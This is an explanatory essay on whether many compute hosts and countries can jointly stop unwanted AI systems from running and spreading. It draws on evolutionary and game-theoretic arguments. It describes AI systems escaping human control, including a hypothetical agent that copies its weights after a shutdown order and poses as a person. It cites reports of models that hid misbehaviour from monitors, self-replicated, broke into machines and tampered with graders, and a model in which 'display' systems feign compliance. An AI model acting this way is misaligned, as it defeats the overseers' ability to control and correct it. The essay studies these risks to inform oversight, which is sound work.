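# The weakest-link problem when many computing providers and countries decide which AI systems may run

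## Human control of computing as a check on AI reproduction

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that people own, and the owners can refuse customers. Several writers see this as a reason to expect that humans will keep control over which AI systems spread and which die out. In debates about AI risk, the weakest-link problem is the doubt that this safeguard will work when there are many owners. If a hundred companies refuse to run a dangerous system and one agrees, the system still runs, so everyone's protection depends on the least careful owner.

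Human control of computing entered the literature as a safeguard through a dispute among philosophers, biologists and AI researchers over whether AI systems will evolve by natural selection. Knowing what an AI system physically depends on makes that dispute easier to understand.

### What an AI system needs to run

Most of a modern AI system is its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine the system's output for a given input. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it over a fast connection within an hour or two, at almost no cost, but the copy produces output only when it is loaded into the memory of fast chips. A system with 670 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 670 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one running copy needs at least nine of them. At full load, nine H100s draw about 6 kilowatts,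 roughly what five American homes use on average.

Few users of AI own such machines. Most rent them from a host, a firm or public body that lets others run software on its computers. Hosts range from Amazon Web Services to companies with a few racks of servers. The host charges customers for chips, power, cooling and a network connection. Each job that a customer runs there, whether it trains a new model or runs copies of an existing one, is a workload. The host buys its chips and electricity from suppliers who could cut it off, and it answers to the regulators of the country it operates in. A gatekeeper here means anyone who can stop an AI system from running, whether host, supplier or regulator. Small models can run on a laptop without any gatekeeper's consent, so the safeguard covers only systems too big for that.

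Writers on the subject borrow the word "reproduction" from biology. An AI system reproduces when somebody runs another copy of it, or runs a successor that it helped to design. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, put the analogy into equations. In his model the number of copies of program *n* in the next generation is

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ · fₘ · yₘ(t)

where yₘ(t) is the present number of copies of program *m*, Qₙₘ is the probability that *m* designs *n* as its successor, and fₘ is the amount of computing that humans allocate to the descendants of *m*. People do not choose Q, which depends on what the program does when it runs. They do choose f. A program whose f is zero leaves no descendants, however good its designs. Harris puts f in human hands because humans control computing resources, "at least at the time of writing".

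### Selfish machines and domesticated ones

The dispute began with a worry raised by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in the United States. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, new versions descend from old ones, and firms copy the successful designs and drop the rest.

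Hendrycks argues that such selection favours selfish agents, meaning agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival instructs its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the first agent's options and a few more, so it sometimes does better, and the rival gains ground. Across many firms and armies, he expects this to multiply agents that deceive people, seek power and resist deactivation, although nobody set out to build them. Companies that hesitate to hand decisions to AI lose to companies that don't. Once AI systems run the development of new AI systems, people have less influence over each later generation, and generations may follow one another in minutes. One conscientious developer cannot prevent this, because less conscientious developers will outcompete it. Hendrycks presents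 the full scenario as speculative, but he thinks the pressure behind it is real.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, but the conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. For thousands of years people killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, and most breeds became meek. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only half domesticated by that test, since most of them roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. AI systems meet the test because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. The selfishness that Hendrycks fears comes from blind selection, which works without foresight, and Boudry and Friederich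 see none in the AI industry.

Hendrycks's case rests on competition, so Boudry and Friederich also need to show that competing firms can select for safety. They point to aviation, where rival airlines made flying far safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished crashes, and to nuclear power, where early critics wrongly expected competition between operators to erode safety standards. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, extends the point to rival states, arguing that even a hostile government gains nothing from an AI that ignores its makers' aims. Boudry and Friederich admit that the comparison is imperfect. A reactor fails in a few ways that engineers understand, whereas AI has too many uses for regulators to list its failures in advance, and engineers often cannot explain what a trained system does. Another difference is that a plane crash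 kills the airline's own customers, while the victims of a misused AI system are often people who never chose it and whose displeasure does not hurt its owner.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated AI system may still be dangerous. An army could have complete control over the reproduction of its AI systems and use it to select those that kill most effectively. They also concede to Hendrycks that AI systems could "go feral", as animals do when they escape human control and breed on their own. The systems could copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for processing time and money. Blind selection could then set in, which would be gravely dangerous. Boudry and Friederich write that to prevent this, humans "must always stay in control of their reproductive actions", but they cannot rule out that a rogue actor might start such a competition on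 purpose or that someone might release a self-copying system by mistake.

AI systems that rely on human hardware can still evolve. The blogger bturtel notes in *Darwin's LLMs* that a replicator need not build its own vehicle, since parasites live in bodies built by other genes. Control of computing can also fail when there is only one owner, even a careful one. Harris considers a case where the people who allocate computing personally judge the candidates, and a system can raise its score beyond its real ability by deceiving them. Evolution then selects for both ability and deception, so he would rather tie reproduction to objective tests. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a related result for agents that search among variants of themselves, finding that if the target is slightly wrong, more search only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour faster.

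### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the criteria. Boudry himself remarked that this distinction is close to the one between domesticated and feral, but Müller and his colleagues are much less confident than he is that AI will stay in the breeder scenario.

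The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, reports two reasons. Farmers bred cattle and crops for traits that did not affect the farmers' control, while AI developers breed for cognitive ability, the trait most likely to help a system escape control. And unless control is perfect, it favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The proposed remedy is centralised control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". *Robot Evolution* (2021), an earlier paper on the ethics of self-reproducing robots, considered a similar arrangement in which robots would reproduce only in one centre or a few, each with a switch to halt the process, but the market for rented computing has no such centre.

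Müller and colleagues also object that the domestication argument presumes centralised control over copying and variation. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as many now do, hobbyists, customers and competitors copy and modify the model and decide which versions last. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry.

Boudry published his answer in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He argues that selection by many people with different aims still counts as human breeding. Thousands of farmers who never consulted one another produced the crop varieties of medieval Europe, and varied aims make it less likely that all lines will converge on one selfish type. Some people will breed AI for fraud or attacks, but he attributes that harm to human intentions,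 not blind evolution, as when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette. Müller and colleagues believe that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent that rewrites its own code, brings AI closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because its human designers chose the programming tests that decide which versions survive.

He concedes that self-copying AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus firms, in which neither side wins for good.

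The two sides continued their exchange in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which they did so by breaking into machines. They grant that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents but doubts that anyone can block every way such agents could arise. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in the same journal, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

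### The weakest-link objection

Boudry's point about many breeders answers whether uncoordinated selectors will produce selfish machines, but not whether breeders can end a line that most of them want ended. For example, a medieval farmer could stop sowing a variety of rye he disliked, but his neighbour could keep sowing it.

The weakest-link objection concerns that second question. The claim that humans control reproduction treats humanity as one agent, but Amazon and many other firms and public bodies rent out servers, each deciding about its own machines under the laws of its own country. The owner of the only kennel can end a dog's line by refusing to breed from it, but a host that refuses a workload may not stop it, because the customer can go elsewhere. In Harris's notation, f is the sum of what all the hosts grant, so it is zero only if every grant is zero. A large AI system needs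 a host, and any host could refuse, so humans could stop the system if every host able to run it refused. This does not show that humans can be relied on to stop it. The objection does not assume that most hosts are careless, that some host is sure to say yes, or that one small host could run a system on a dangerous scale. The objection is only that the domestication argument needs a further premise about coordination. Boudry and Friederich raise a related point, that competing firms can jointly bring about results none of them intended, but they apply it to what kinds of AI the market breeds.

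The objection matters only for systems that gatekeepers would want to keep out. An unwanted workload is one that most gatekeepers would refuse if they recognised it. Suppose an AI agent copies its weights to a rented server after its developer has ordered a shutdown. Posing as a person, it pays the bill with money it earned online and opens accounts with other hosts. Or suppose a criminal group downloads a published model, trains away its refusals of harmful requests, and pays for servers by ordinary means to run hundreds of copies that write ransomware and bargain with victims. A host that unknowingly serves either customer is in a different position from one that knows and continues. Gatekeepers would disagree about a targeting system for a government's army, and it counts as unwanted here only if most of them would refuse it, whatever one thinks of it morally.

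Whether the objection defeats the safeguard depends on several questions that the evolutionary dispute barely covers. These include how many gatekeepers there are, whether a minor host has enough chips to make its consent dangerous, and whether a host could tell the criminal group's copies from a software company's. Some firm or government may gain by serving a customer that the others turned away, and it is not obvious that any law would stop it. Past attempts in other fields to coordinate refusals across many firms and countries should help in estimating the odds here. If the hosts cannot all be persuaded, it also matters whether the few suppliers they depend on could refuse instead.

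## Why refusal by most hosts may not be enough

### Three ways in which efforts combine

Economists studied weakest links in their work on shared goods, such as clean air or flood protection. They asked how much of a good a group gets when each member decides separately what to contribute. Most assumed that the contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that in many practical cases they combine differently.

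Write xᵢ for the contribution of member *i* and X for the amount that everybody enjoys. Under the sum rule, X is the total of all the xᵢ. If the households of a town burn less coal, the air improves a little with each of them, and one household's effort can make up for another's neglect. Under the weakest-link rule,

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

which is the form it has in Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, where he repaired one of his diagrams. If each farmer on a low coast keeps up his own stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, and an extra metre on a careful neighbour's stretch protects nobody. Each farmer has a veto over the safety of all. Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest contribution. When several laboratories look for a vaccine, the public benefits from the best result and the weaker ones add nothing.

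Refusing a workload follows the weakest-link rule. Let xᵢ be 1 if host *i* refuses the workload and 0 if it admits it. The system stays off every machine only if the smallest xᵢ is 1. The customer faces the best-shot rule, since it needs only one good offer. The sum rule also matters for how much the system can run, because chips rented from several holdouts (hosts that still serve what others refuse) add up. Harris's f is a sum of this kind.

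In theory, the weakest-link rule leaves the least room for free riding, or enjoying a benefit that others provide, because a farmer who neglects his wall is not protected by his neighbour's higher one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules on participants who chose one after another. As the theory predicted, free riding was lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. This result offers little reassurance about computing, because a farmer who neglects his wall floods his own fields, whereas a host that admits a ransomware gang earns money from it and most of the victims are other people.

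### The chance that every host refuses

Even hosts that all want to refuse will make mistakes. Suppose that *n* hosts are able to run an unwanted workload, and that each of them wrongly accepts it with probability *e*. One host refuses with probability 1 − e. Two hosts that judge independently both refuse with probability (1 − e)², and the chance of unanimous refusal by all *n* is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The figures in the table illustrate the formula and are not estimates for real hosts.

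| Number of hosts | e = 5% | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

If each host wrongly accepts 1% of unwanted applications, independently of the others, ten hosts will all refuse such an application about 90% of the time, but a hundred hosts will do so only about 37% of the time, because on average one of them accepts. For a hundred hosts to reach 90%, the error rate e must be about 0.1%, or one wrong acceptance in roughly 950 unwanted applications. The protection depends roughly on the product of e and the number of hosts n, so if there are ten times as many hosts, each host's error rate must be about a tenth as high to give the same protection.

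Real hosts would have different values of e, so the formula becomes the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), which can't be larger than its smallest factor. If 99 careful hosts each err 0.1% of the time and one careless host errs 40% of the time, all 100 refuse in 54% of cases. Making the 99 careful hosts perfect would raise that to only 60%, while cutting the careless host's error rate to 10% would raise it to 82%. A holdout accepts every time, so its factor is zero and so is the product, however careful the other hosts are.

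Repeated applications make it less likely that every host will refuse. Suppose a customer applies to ten hosts every month, and each host judges each application afresh and has a 1% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them refuse falls from 90% after one month to 30% after a year. The customer may also learn from each refusal which answer aroused suspicion. If the first of a hundred hosts has a 1% chance of accepting, and that chance rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each refusal, the chance that all hundred refuse is about 0.2%, compared with 37% if the chance of acceptance stayed at 1%.

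Hosts are more likely to all refuse an unwanted customer if they share decisions. If a hundred hosts judge independently and each wrongly accepts 1% of unwanted customers, they all refuse about 37% of the time. If they follow one common decision with the same error rate, they all refuse 99% of the time, however many hosts there are. A shared blocklist comes close to this, since the first host to recognise the customer reports it and the others act on the report. If the list covers nine in ten unwanted customers and the hosts judge the rest independently, all hundred refuse about 94% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37).

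The gain from a shared blocklist lasts only while the customer keeps the same identity, because the list does not cover a new one. When a shared decision is wrong, all hundred hosts either admit a customer they should have refused or turn away a harmless one. A blocklist helps hosts that would otherwise make a mistake, but a holdout can ignore it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. They imagine a group whose members all care only about the common good. Any member can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges alone whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, it will happen if even one member overrates it. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner, Thomas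 Austin, did because he expected a few rabbits to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In an invented example, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

In this model, each member's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If *p* is the probability that a member mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of *N* members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the chance that unanimous refusal fails, with p in place of e. When the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one member acts is then about 50% with four members and, by the same formula, about 97% with twenty.

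Nobody in this model is greedy or biased, so the problem would arise even in a market where every host means well. As a group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it, and the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues add that the curse is milder when people can undo the step. A host can evict a customer it should not have admitted, but this undoes the step only if the system has not already copied itself to another host.

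A joint refusal can also be seen as a project that any single host can spoil. Bostrom and colleagues treat a project that one party can block as the same problem as a project that one party can carry out alone. Their example is a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused to weep, so Baldr was not released.

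"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when any member of a group can act alone, each should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. Members can do this by pooling what they know, or without communicating at all. Each member asks what would be true if theirs were the most favourable estimate in the group, since only then does their decision change the outcome. In one version of the model, a sole decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but the estimate should exceed 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. Applied to computing, a host should consider that thirty others may already have refused the same customer, possibly for good reasons. A host can reason this way without a blocklist, but it has to care about the outcome and know roughly how many other hosts there are.

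Members of a group can also defer to a common authority, such as a law or a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between nations, because the nation that judges a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. National rules may still reduce the problem. Suppose a hundred hosts each decide independently whether to run a system that should be refused, and each errs 1% of the time. The chance that all refuse is 37%. If the hosts are spread over ten countries, and each country makes one decision for all its hosts with the same error rate, the chance rises to 90%. A vote among countries may not bind all of them. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which four of five nations will abide by a vote on a risky project, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The paper sees a case for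 excluding the fifth nation from the vote, out of fairness and to encourage others to comply, but an excluded country can still run its machines.

The main objection to the principle is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the relevant voters might include outsiders who would have wanted the leak. They also think the curse can be real even if it has done more good than harm, for instance by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The objection applies to hosts too, since a mechanism that guarantees unanimous refusal would also block a system that the majority has misjudged.

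### What happens in weakest-link experiments

The arithmetic so far treats e as fixed, as though a host took the same care whatever it expected of the others. Experiments suggest that care falls as the group grows. The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round the members of a group choose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another, and then learn the lowest number that anyone chose. Each player's payment in dollars is

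0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns $0.10. Higher numbers stand for more effort, which costs the player money and pays off only if everyone else makes it too.

A player does best by matching the lowest number chosen by the others. Each of the seven outcomes in which all players choose the same number is therefore stable. If everyone else chooses 7, a player who chooses less only loses money, so the one reason to choose less than 7 is the fear that somebody else will. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects the results of this experiment and several later ones of the same design. The table gives the lowest number chosen in the fifth round.

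| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Pairs nearly always reach the best outcome, while groups of eight or more end up with the worst. In the original experiment's seven large groups, the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round after the third. Weber notes that groups could not recover once they had reached the worst outcome, and that talking helps small groups but large ones still have difficulty.

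For hosts, choosing the number 7 means running expensive checks on every customer. A host that expects some competitor to admit the customer anyway has little reason to pay for them, and if many hosts think this way, they all become careless. The students in the laboratory failed even though none of them could gain by being the weakest link, whereas a host does gain by admitting a customer others have refused. But the students were playing for cents and could not see who had chosen the low number, while hosts have years to talk, publish their rules and name a careless competitor.

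Weber also pointed out that large firms and communities do coordinate, and that most of them began small, so he tested whether growing slowly would help. In five control sessions, twelve students played together from the start, and the lowest number fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students began alone and the rest joined slowly, mostly one at a time, after watching the group's results. Five of these nine groups kept the lowest number at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and three of the five kept it at 7. In three more sessions, the newcomers joined without seeing the earlier results, and the lowest number had fallen to 1 in all three groups by the time they had eight members.

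Slow growth did not always work, even when the group's history was known. Members of one group came to expect the lowest number to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and they adjusted their choices to match. In a companion experiment, Weber let four students decide how fast their groups should grow. All four went too fast, though two succeeded after starting again. Careful hosts might therefore do best to agree on checks among a few firms, then admit others who have seen the agreement work. But a market has no manager who can hold back new entrants, and a host can open for business without joining any group.

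Another remedy is to let players choose their partners. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, found that this freedom led groups to coordinate fully on the best outcome and made them about 50% better off. In a working-paper version, Riedl and his co-authors traced the success to exclusion. Players who chose high numbers excluded those who chose low ones in the early rounds, and the excluded players learned to choose high numbers too, whatever the group's size.

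Exclusion works so well in the game because an excluded player's low number no longer affects the players who excluded him. Hosts can cut off a careless competitor, but the AI system it runs can still attack them and their customers. Exclusion would help only if it took away something the competitor needs, such as its network connection or its supply of chips.

### How much refusal is enough

If the aim is to keep a system from running anywhere, one willing host undoes all the refusals. But stopping a system from spreading may not require every host to refuse, just as smallpox died out although health workers never vaccinated everyone.

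Take an AI system that copies itself from host to host, and suppose that each copy would lead to R new copies on other hosts if nobody refused. Now let a share v of hosts refuse, and let copies reach hosts at random. Each copy leads on average to R(1 − v) new ones, so the system dwindles if R(1 − v) is below 1, which means

v > 1 − 1/R

If each copy of an AI system would make five new copies when no host refused (R = 5), more than 80% of hosts must refuse for the number of copies to shrink. If 90% refuse, each generation is half the size of the last, so 100 copies become 50, then 25, and eventually almost none. If only 70% refuse, each generation is 1.5 times the size of the last, and 100 copies grow to more than 5,700 in ten generations. In Harris's terms, if f counts new copies per existing copy, a line of AI systems dies out at any f below 1, not only at zero. Under this analogy, nearly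 a fifth of hosts could accept a system without the number of copies growing, though the analogy does not predict how real AI systems would spread.

The weak point in the comparison is the assumption of random arrival. A virus does not choose whom it infects, but someone who rents servers can look for a willing host, and so could an AI agent. Suppose that every attempt to make a new copy goes on through up to k randomly chosen hosts before it ends. It fails only if all k refuse, which has a probability of vᵏ, so the threshold becomes

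v > (1 − 1/R)^(1/k)

With R = 5, the share of hosts that must refuse to stop the system's growth is 80% if it tries one host for each new copy, 93% if it tries three, 98% if it tries ten and 99.8% if it tries a hundred. The more hosts it tries, the closer this threshold gets to 100%. If the system already knows a willing host, refusals by other hosts do not slow its growth until that host runs out of chips.

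Hosts can also lower R by removing copies faster. If a copy makes one new copy every two days and runs for ten days before its host notices and deletes it, R is 5. If hosts notice after four days, R falls to 2, and the threshold for random arrival falls from 80% to 50%. Late refusal therefore still helps, provided the copies have not already moved to hosts that never check for them.

How much refusal humans need therefore depends on what they want to prevent. To keep an unwanted system from ever running, they need every host able to run it to refuse, including those that would admit it by mistake. To keep it from growing, they need a share of hosts between 1 − 1/R and almost 100% to refuse, depending on how well the system can search for hosts. To keep it from having much effect, they need refusal by hosts that together own most of the computing, so the sum rule applies. Suppose the hosts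 that don't refuse own 2,000 suitable chips in total. A system with 670 billion weights needs nine chips per copy, so these hosts can run at most 222 copies, regardless of how many other hosts refused.

Whether 222 copies matter depends on what they do. They could run a serious fraud but not replace a country's civil service. For a system that could help someone build a biological weapon, one copy may be enough, and preventing the harm would then mean keeping the system from running at all. The weakest-link objection therefore applies in full only to systems that can do great harm with a few copies. For other systems, each additional refusal helps, because it leaves the customer with fewer chips, higher prices or a longer search.

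The economist Richard Cornes (2007) studied such in-between cases, called "weaker-link" goods, in which the smallest contributions count most but the others still count. Hirshleifer's strict rule, under which only the smallest contribution counts, is the extreme case. Weaker-link goods have a single equilibrium, whereas the minimum-effort game has seven. If hosts' refusals combine in this way, the result depends less on what each host expects of the others, and the collapse seen in the laboratory is a less obvious danger.

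### Control that leaks

Refusal also affects which AI systems spread, and it may favour those that are good at getting round it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models this with four types of AI system that compete to leave the most copies. A self-directed system spends all its resources on replication, while a compliant system spends a fraction c of them on services to humans. Humans cut replication by a share π for any system they judge self-directed, for example by withholding computing. They misjudge self-directed and compliant systems with the same probability, ε. The other two types avoid the penalty. A display system is self-directed but uses some resources to look compliant, and an escape system uses some to replicate outside the channels that humans control.

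Relative to a system that pays no cost and no penalty, the growth factors are:

- self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- display: 1 − c_D
- escape: 1 − c_E

where c_D and c_E are the costs of display and escape. Lo and Zhao work through an example in which compliance costs 10%, display 15% and escape 20%, and the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time.

| Penalty π | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
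|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Under the weak penalty, the self-directed type does best because the penalty reduces its replication by only 9% on average, while serving humans reduces replication by 10%. Under the medium penalty, the compliant type does best. Under the strong penalty, the display type, which has learned to look compliant, does best even though display reduces replication more than compliance does. This happens because evaluators mistake one compliant system in ten for a self-directed one, so a harsher penalty reduces the compliant type's replication more, while the losses from display and escape stay the same. In this example, compliance does best only when the penalty π is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Refusing everything that looks self-directed (π = 1) therefore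 favors the display type.

Better evaluation widens the range of penalties that work. The upper limit on the penalty is

(min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

If evaluators erred 5% of the time instead of 10%, the upper limit on the penalty would be above 1, so no penalty would be too strong. At an error rate of 30%, the upper limit falls below the lower one, so no penalty makes compliance the best strategy. Strict refusal therefore works only if hosts are good at telling honest customers from dishonest ones, and otherwise it mainly hurts the honest.

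The upper limit also contains a minimum, so the cheapest way to escape the rules determines how strict they can be. When hosts refuse a workload, one way to escape is to rent from a holdout. Suppose a new holdout lowers the cost of escape from 20% to 11%. The upper limit then drops to about 0.111, below the lower limit of 0.123, and no penalty in the example favours compliance any longer. In this model, a holdout keeps one bad system running and also removes the other systems' reason to comply.

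Lo and Zhao find a similar weakness among the people who evaluate AI systems. Telling aligned systems from self-directed ones takes effort, but people who make no effort also benefit. If the benefits are entirely shared, selection among humans removes the careful evaluators. If the evaluators keep part of the benefit, careful evaluation can survive, but only where enough people already practise it. The students in the minimum-effort game faced a similar problem, since each one's effort was worthwhile only if the others made it too.

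Gains from control may disappear once the penalties end, because each type then grows or shrinks according to whatever advantages remain. In one example, alignment reduces reproduction by 5% per AI generation, human help no longer favours aligned systems, and AI systems go through fifty generations in one human generation. Over that human generation, the fully aligned type shrinks to about 8% of its initial size relative to the self-directed type. Display systems are a worse case because they look aligned while control lasts but are self-directed throughout.

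Lo and Zhao cite experiments from 2025 as evidence that penalties can have such effects. Researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models concealed the misbehaviour and continued it, which resembles display. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, in which much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case tests Lo and Zhao's model, because both involve agents that adapted to one developer's training or grading, not lines of systems competing over many generations.

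Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities involved. The AI systems in their model inherit a fixed type and do not plan, whereas a more capable system might work out in advance what its evaluators look for. The model also leaves out the companies that develop and deploy AI, and it represents the decisions of all the hosts with a single penalty. In a real market, the penalty for escaping would depend on how many hosts do not refuse, what they charge and how many spare chips they have.

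## How many gatekeepers there are and how much computing each holds

Whether refusal can work depends on how many hosts could run an unwanted workload and how many chips would remain available if the largest hosts turned it away. There is no global register of hosts, although Norway now requires its data-centre operators to register with the government. So researchers have compiled lists from chip makers' accounts, cloud companies' websites and directories of rental firms. These lists range from six hosts to 588.

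### Who owns the chips

The research institute Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and public statements. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with 2.3 times the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.3. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google ranks first, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designed itself. That was roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million.

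Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the beginning of 2024. Chinese companies, including the cloud providers Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separately estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5% and 13%. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia, so the ownership figures are least reliable for small hosts.

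Neoclouds are newer companies, smaller than the hyperscalers, that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen American and European neoclouds combined. Some large owners bought chips mainly for their own use. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in two data centres near Memphis, and the carmaker Tesla reported 120,000 in September 2025. The table combines these estimates, using a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

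| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| All Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | 1% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 16% |

Most of the world's hosts are in the last row. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it, but thinks neoclouds may own most of the computing in that row. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and many of them probably also belong to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", data centres outside the United States that governments promote and companies usually own. Sovereign AI brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. The table's figures cover only ownership. As Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* explains, they do not show the country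 where a chip is located, and they count a rented chip under the cloud company, not the customer who uses it.

A private owner is a gatekeeper for its own machines but may not host other people's AI systems. Meta has no cloud division, so a criminal group cannot open an account there. An owner with idle chips can start renting them out without anyone building a new data centre. SpaceX, which built its data centres for xAI, now rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

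Governments own supercomputers too, mainly for scientists and the military. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in 2023 that 32% of the machines on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers were in China, 25% in the United States and 21% in the European Union. Most scientific supercomputers were not designed for AI, but a few could run large AI workloads. LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 AI-capable chips made by AMD, enough to hold more than a thousand copies of a model with 670 billion weights. Members of the public cannot simply rent LUMI with a credit card, so public machines add gatekeepers without adding many easy ways around the rules.

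### Small hosts, resellers and marketplaces

viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026) has the longest list, covering 588 companies that offered graphics processing units (GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100) for rent in July 2026. Of these, 375 run their own hardware, 76 are resellers that rent computing from a host and rent it out to their own customers, 32 are marketplaces that pool machines from many owners, and 105 are unclassified. viabandwidth could confirm from network records that 157 of the 375 run their machines on their own network.

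viabandwidth is a commercial directory, with an interest in a long list, and it sells sponsorship of the report. It counts companies and not chips, and it goes by what they advertise without inspecting the machines. Its categories are also loose. The number of marketplaces is 32 when the report sorts companies by where their computing comes from and 53 when it sorts them by type of business.

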